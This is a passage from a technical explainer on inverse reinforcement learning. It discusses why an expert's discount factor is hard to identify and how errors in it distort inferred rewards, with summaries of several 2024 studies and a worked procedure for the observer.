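These results assume that the observer knows each expert's $\gamma$. Without that knowledge, the observer can learn only the product $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,v(x)$ from two experts in the $s_0$/$x$ example. If the first expert chooses R 20% of the time and the second 10%, $v(x)$ could be 2 with discount factors 0.4 apart, or 4 with discount factors 0.2 apart.

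Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, tried to learn several experts' discount factors and their shared reward together. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state the expert enters, which leaves fewer unknowns. They searched a grid of discount factors in steps of 0.01 for combinations that could explain softmax experts exactly. With three experts, only the true discount factors fit in each of three small test problems. With two experts in the simplest problem, every pair of different discount factors fit, each with its own reward. About 40% of those rewards transferred badly, losing on average more than half of the attainable return in new environments.

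Extending existing methods in the obvious way to fit the discount factor can go wrong. When Yao and colleagues used Ng and Russell's linear programme to choose the discount factors, it gave two experts who behaved differently the same value of 1. Maximum likelihood has another problem if it weights the log-probability of the decision at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and also fits $\gamma$. Log-probabilities are negative, so lowering $\gamma$ can increase the weighted sum without improving any prediction. Weights that don't depend on the fitted $\gamma$ would avoid this.

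Yao and colleagues' algorithm for softmax experts searches for discount factors under which a single reward lets the learner match every expert's discounted visits. In the simplest problem, the true discount factors were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95, and the algorithm estimated 0.53, 0.82 and 0.98. It ranked the discount factors correctly in all three problems, so it can be used to identify which expert plans furthest ahead, but its estimates were often far off.

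The algorithm accepts an approximate match, so many more combinations pass than in the grid search, where only the true values fitted three experts. Among these combinations, it favours the one with the largest total discounted entropy, which rises with $\gamma$. That probably explains why eight of the nine learned discount factors were too high and none was too low. The learned rewards were more useful than these errors suggest. Using them in new environments lost an average of 21% of the attainable return in the simplest problem, 4% in another and almost nothing in the third.

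### How much a small error can matter

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied what an observer can guarantee when the assumed $\gamma$ is slightly wrong. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. They prove that if actions have any effect on the next state, even a tiny error in $\gamma$ rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5. The result holds for both optimal and softmax experts.

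In the $s_0$/$x$ example, suppose the expert's true $\gamma$ is 0.91 and the observer assumes 0.9. For any number $k$, the observer can explain the expert's behavior with a reward of $-1.61 - 0.9k$ for R and $k - 0.69$ for each action in $x$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the terms in $k$ cancel, and an expert with this reward would choose R 20% of the time. At the true $\gamma$ of 0.91, $0.01k$ remains, so an expert with this reward would choose R almost always if $k = 1{,}000$ and almost never if $k = -1{,}000$.

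These rewards are extreme, and Skalse and Abate point out that their result is a worst case, which restrictions on the reward may make less severe. If the observer knows that no reward in the example exceeds 10 in magnitude, $k$ must lie between about −9.3 and 9.3, and the frequency of R stays between 19% and 22%. A cap helps less in long tasks, where small rewards add up to large values. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a state can have a value of 100. By the conversion formula, assuming a discount factor of 0.98 can then change an inferred reward by as much as 1, the size of the largest true reward.

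A wrong temperature does much less damage, because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. An observer of human experts should therefore worry more about $\gamma$, especially since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, as Skalse and Abate note.

### Assuming a shorter horizon on purpose

An observer who knows the expert's $\gamma$ may still imitate the expert better by fitting with a lower one. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* bounds the return that a learner loses by using $\hat\gamma$ in place of the expert's $\gamma_0$:

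$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0 - \hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}\,R_{\max} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded decisions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, and $\Pi_{\hat\gamma}$ is the set of policies that are optimal at $\hat\gamma$ for some permitted reward. Lowering $\hat\gamma$ shrinks the first term, which reflects overfitting to scarce data, but increases the second, which reflects short-sightedness.

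The bound is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for predicting the loss. With $\gamma_0 = 0.99$ and $\hat\gamma = 0.9$, the second term alone is $90R_{\max}$, while no policy can lose more than $100R_{\max}$. The claim that more policies can be optimal under a longer horizon requires fixing which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. Without that condition, any policy can be made optimal, even at $\gamma = 0$, by rewarding only the actions it takes, so a low $\gamma$ alone doesn't prevent overfitting.

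The experiments give stronger support. They used two IRL algorithms on four kinds of grid task with $\gamma_0 = 0.99$, and counted the states in which the learner's action differed from the expert's. The best $\hat\gamma$ was below 0.99 in every task. The search didn't include values above 0.99, but with limited data the errors rose sharply as $\hat\gamma$ approached 0.99.

The best $\hat\gamma$ was high with very few recordings, fell with a moderate amount of data, and rose again with more. A high value helped when recordings were scarce because planning over a long horizon let the learner guess sensible actions in states it had never seen. The observer can choose $\hat\gamma$ by cross-validation, fitting on 80% of the recorded decisions and testing on the remaining 20%. In these tasks, this worked almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

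The score measured how well the learner imitated the expert, so a $\hat\gamma$ that scores well is not an estimate of the expert's own discount factor, and the reward fitted with it may not resemble the true reward. An observer who wants to know what the expert values shouldn't choose $\gamma$ by this score.

### A procedure for the observer

The best evidence about $\gamma$ comes from outside the recordings. If an operator's job has a 2% chance of ending each week, the weekly discount factor should be at most 0.98. The observer can also run a short experiment that offers the expert the same reward at several delays, as in the calculation that recovered 0.8. The result then has to be converted to the model's time step.

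If the evidence gives only a range for the discount factor, the observer should refit the reward at several values of $\gamma$ across that range, and use each reward only with the $\gamma$ that produced it. When rewards are unrestricted, every $\gamma$ fits, so goodness of fit won't identify the right one. When the reward has a fixed formula, one $\gamma$ may fit better only because it compensates for a mistake in the formula. Recordings of the expert after a change in delays or transition probabilities are a better test, as long as the rewards stayed the same.

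The observer can then report the conclusions that hold across the whole range, some of which hold at every discount factor. For example, for the expert who chose L 80% of the time, L earns $\ln 4 + \gamma \ln 2$ more than R followed by "good", and this difference is between 1.39 and 2.08 for every $\gamma$. In the delay example, every value of $\gamma$ in the table implies that the expert will wait more often if the delay falls to one step, but the predicted frequency ranges from 17% to nearly 100%, so the observer can't say whether the expert will usually wait. If outside evidence narrows $\gamma$ to between 0.75 and 0.85, the predicted frequency ranges from 78% to more than 99%, and the observer can say that the expert will usually wait.
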